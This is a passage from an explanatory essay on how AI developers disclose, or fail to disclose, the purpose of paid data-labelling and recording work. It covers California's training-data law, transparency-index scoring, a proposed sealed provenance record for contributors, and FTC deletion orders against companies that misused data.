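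California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems offered to the public. Under *Civil Code section 3111* (Public.Law), a developer must post documentation on its website before each release or substantial modification. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) counts 12 required topics. The most relevant to paid work are the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether they contain personal information, and when the developer collected them. The list does not include who produced the data, on what terms, or what they knew about its use.

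Developers have met these requirements with brief disclosures. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all of the company's systems in one short page and mentions information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". It says that users can opt out of training, but offers human trainers no such choice. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared this page with Anthropic's longer one and found that neither company identifies specific datasets. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) discloses that the company commissioned some of its datasets.

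Some developers describe the work more fully elsewhere. Anthropic explains in a notice about how it trains its models that human reviewers judge several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Someone who rates chatbot answers would recognise her job in that description, but she couldn't tell from it whether she was working for Anthropic or a competitor.

Contributors may soon learn even less, because xAI, Elon Musk's company, sued California in December 2025 over its training data law. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), xAI argued that training datasets are valuable because they are secret. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. xAI appealed, and Popular AI reports that the appeal court heard the case on 18 November and had published no decision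 by 28 November. The company argues that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what data to collect. By that reasoning, a list of vendors would be especially sensitive, since a competitor could hire the same ones. CAIDP, a nonprofit that supports the law, replies in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that the law does not require companies to disclose model weights or source code.

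The disclosure duties in California and the EU do not cover many of the uses that contributors object to most. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025) lists an exemption for military and defence systems that developers make available only to a federal entity. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Somali transcribers at Appen could not have learned about a military customer through either law, even if both had existed when they did the work.

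### How the transparency index scores data labour

Outside researchers also grade what developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each. The first edition, in 2023, found all ten companies it scored opaque about data labour. In 2024, several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, which is easier to disclose than the details of a large workforce.

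Three of the 2025 indicators concern people who produce new data. A company gets credit for naming its five largest sources of such data, for publishing the instructions it gives, and for explaining how it pays the workers, where they are and what protections they have. Published instructions would be especially helpful to contributors, who could compare them with the instructions they had followed and perhaps recognise their own project.

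None of the three indicators covers what the workers knew about the client or the end use. A company could earn all three points while its vendors told every contributor that the work was for a different product. The scores also measure only how much a company discloses. Wan and colleagues relied on reports that companies submitted and, for the six companies whose practices they had to research, on public information they gathered themselves. Checking those claims against vendors' job pages would be a different and much larger project. A fourth indicator, for whether a company discloses what it tells contributors about purpose, would be an easy improvement, and readers could then check the company's answer against contributors' accounts.

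### A record that reaches the contributor

Most of these schemes produce a document for a buyer, a regulator or the public. One record could serve all three, and the contributor too, if the client wrote it before the vendor advertised the job. The example below uses the invented order for walking videos, with Eastgate Access as the client.

| Field | Who fills it in | Full record | Contributor's copy |
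|---|---|---|---|
| Number and date | Client | No. 1, 3 March 2026 | Same |
| Client's name | Client | Eastgate Access Ltd | Withheld until March 2027, with a sealed code |
| Kind of client | Client | Private maker of security systems | Same |
| Planned use | Client | Train and test software that recognises people by their walk at building entrances | Same |
| Uses ruled out | Client | Military, police and border control | Same |
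| Not yet decided | Client | Countries where it will sell the product | Same |
| Resale | Client | Only with a new record and each contributor's agreement | Same |
| Wording of the advert | Vendor | Full text, approved by the client | Same |
| Files delivered | Vendor | A code number for each contributor and a list of files | Her own number and files |
| Contact for questions | Vendor | An address that works for five years | Same |

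The row for the advert would have prevented the false statement about fitness apps, because the client has to approve the text and can correct a recruiter's wrong guess. If it doesn't, it shares the blame. The row for undecided matters is useful because a client that leaves it empty is claiming to know everything about the product's future, which should make a contributor suspicious.

If the client signs the contributor's copy, anyone can identify the client from the signature, even if the name is left blank. A third party that both sides trust, such as an audit firm or a union, could instead keep the full record with the client's signature and sign the contributors' copies itself. It could also answer limited questions, such as whether the client has any military customers, without naming the client.

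The sealed code prevents the vendor from later naming a different client. The third party adds a long random number to the client's name and puts both through a hash function, a standard calculation that turns any text into a short code. Without the random number, a contributor could run the names of 500 likely companies through the same calculation and see which one matched. A random number of 128 binary digits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. In March 2027 the third party publishes the name and the number, and contributors repeat the calculation. If the result matches the code they received a year earlier, the name is the one in the original record. Nobody knows a practical way to find a different name and number that would produce the same code.

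This shows only that the record has not changed. Eastgate Access could have lied in March 2026 about what it was building, and the third party would have sealed the false statement. To detect that, an auditor would need to compare the record with the client's internal plans or the product it eventually released. But the record would remove most of the usual uncertainty about a misrepresented purpose, because it would establish what the client stated, when, and what contributors read.

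The record is most likely to fail when the data is resold. Suppose Eastgate sells the videos to a company that makes border surveillance systems. Eastgate promised to get each contributor's agreement first, but the buyer made no promise. It can copy the files without the record, mix them with 40 other datasets and train on them. If Eastgate has gone bankrupt, as Lovo did, the person selling its assets may not even know the record exists. Eastgate could also keep the videos and sell the trained software, which a clause about selling data might not cover.

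The contract can reduce these risks by requiring any buyer to accept the same terms and sign a new record that refers to the old one, and by giving contributors the right to enforce the terms against the buyer directly. It should cover models trained on the data as well as the files. The vendor must then keep contributors' addresses, personal data it would otherwise delete, for as long as a resale is possible. Contributors who would rather have their addresses deleted could choose a ban on resale instead.

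Even so, nothing in a file prevents a buyer from ignoring the contract. A contributor might discover the breach only through a canary, a leak or a familiar voice. Records work best when buyers refuse data that arrives without them, as an art dealer might refuse a painting with no history of ownership. Whether buyers do so depends on whether they have something to lose.

### Sanctions for false statements

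A contributor who relied on a false notice can sue for breach of contract, as Lehrman and Sage did, but regulators can impose penalties that individuals cannot. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer-protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices, including half-truths that would mislead a reasonable person about something that matters to their decision. The FTC said in 2022 that its protections cover gig workers. It had already charged Uber with exaggerating drivers' likely earnings, and Uber paid $20 million in 2017 to settle. A false account of how the data will be used could plausibly fall under the same rule against deception.

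The FTC has also ordered companies to destroy what they built with improperly obtained data. Its first such order, issued in 2019 against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, involved the case most similar to paid data work. Hundreds of thousands of people had received small payments to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app, which also collected data about their friends. The app told users that it would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it did. The FTC ordered the company to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it. By then Cambridge Analytica had been in bankruptcy for more than a year, so the order had little effect on the company.

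The 2021 order against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, was more effective. The company had told users that it would apply facial recognition to their pictures only if they switched the feature on, but it was on by default for most users. Everalbum used faces from users' photos to develop recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The FTC required the company to delete the models and algorithms it had developed from those photos. Similar orders followed against a weight-loss app for children in 2022 and the doorbell-camera company Ring in 2023. The FTC did not charge any of these companies with lying to paid contributors about the purpose of their work.

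Deletion orders suit misrepresented purpose because they take away the benefit of the deception, which a fine may not. A company that saves $200,000 by hiding a purpose still gains after a $50,000 fine, but it may care a great deal about losing the model. It is hard to decide how much to delete. According to OpenAI's summary, GPT-6 Astra learned partly from text that three earlier OpenAI models generated. If a regulator found that a vendor had deceived the people who rated answers for one of those models, an order to delete everything derived from their ratings could reach the newest model too. If only a few thousand ratings were involved, the regulator would probably hesitate to destroy a product that millions of people use, and might instead order the company to pay the raters or retrain the model without their ratings.

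Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that a company has complied with an FTC order. These orders typically last 20 years and require written compliance reports, and a company that breaks one faces heavy fines. But the company itself has to identify which models were built from the data, and it can do this reliably only if it recorded which data it used to train each model. Such records would make an order easier to enforce, which may be one reason some companies would rather not keep them.

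It is unclear how willing the FTC is to bring such cases. In July 2025 the White House called for a review of the agency's past orders to find any that unduly burden AI innovation, and that December the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews. European regulators have comparable powers under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates them, concluded in December 2024 that a regulator could order a company to erase a model developed with unlawfully processed personal data if lesser measures would not be enough. Contributors who supplied their voice or face can bring a complaint on that basis, but labellers would first have to show that their labels count as personal data.
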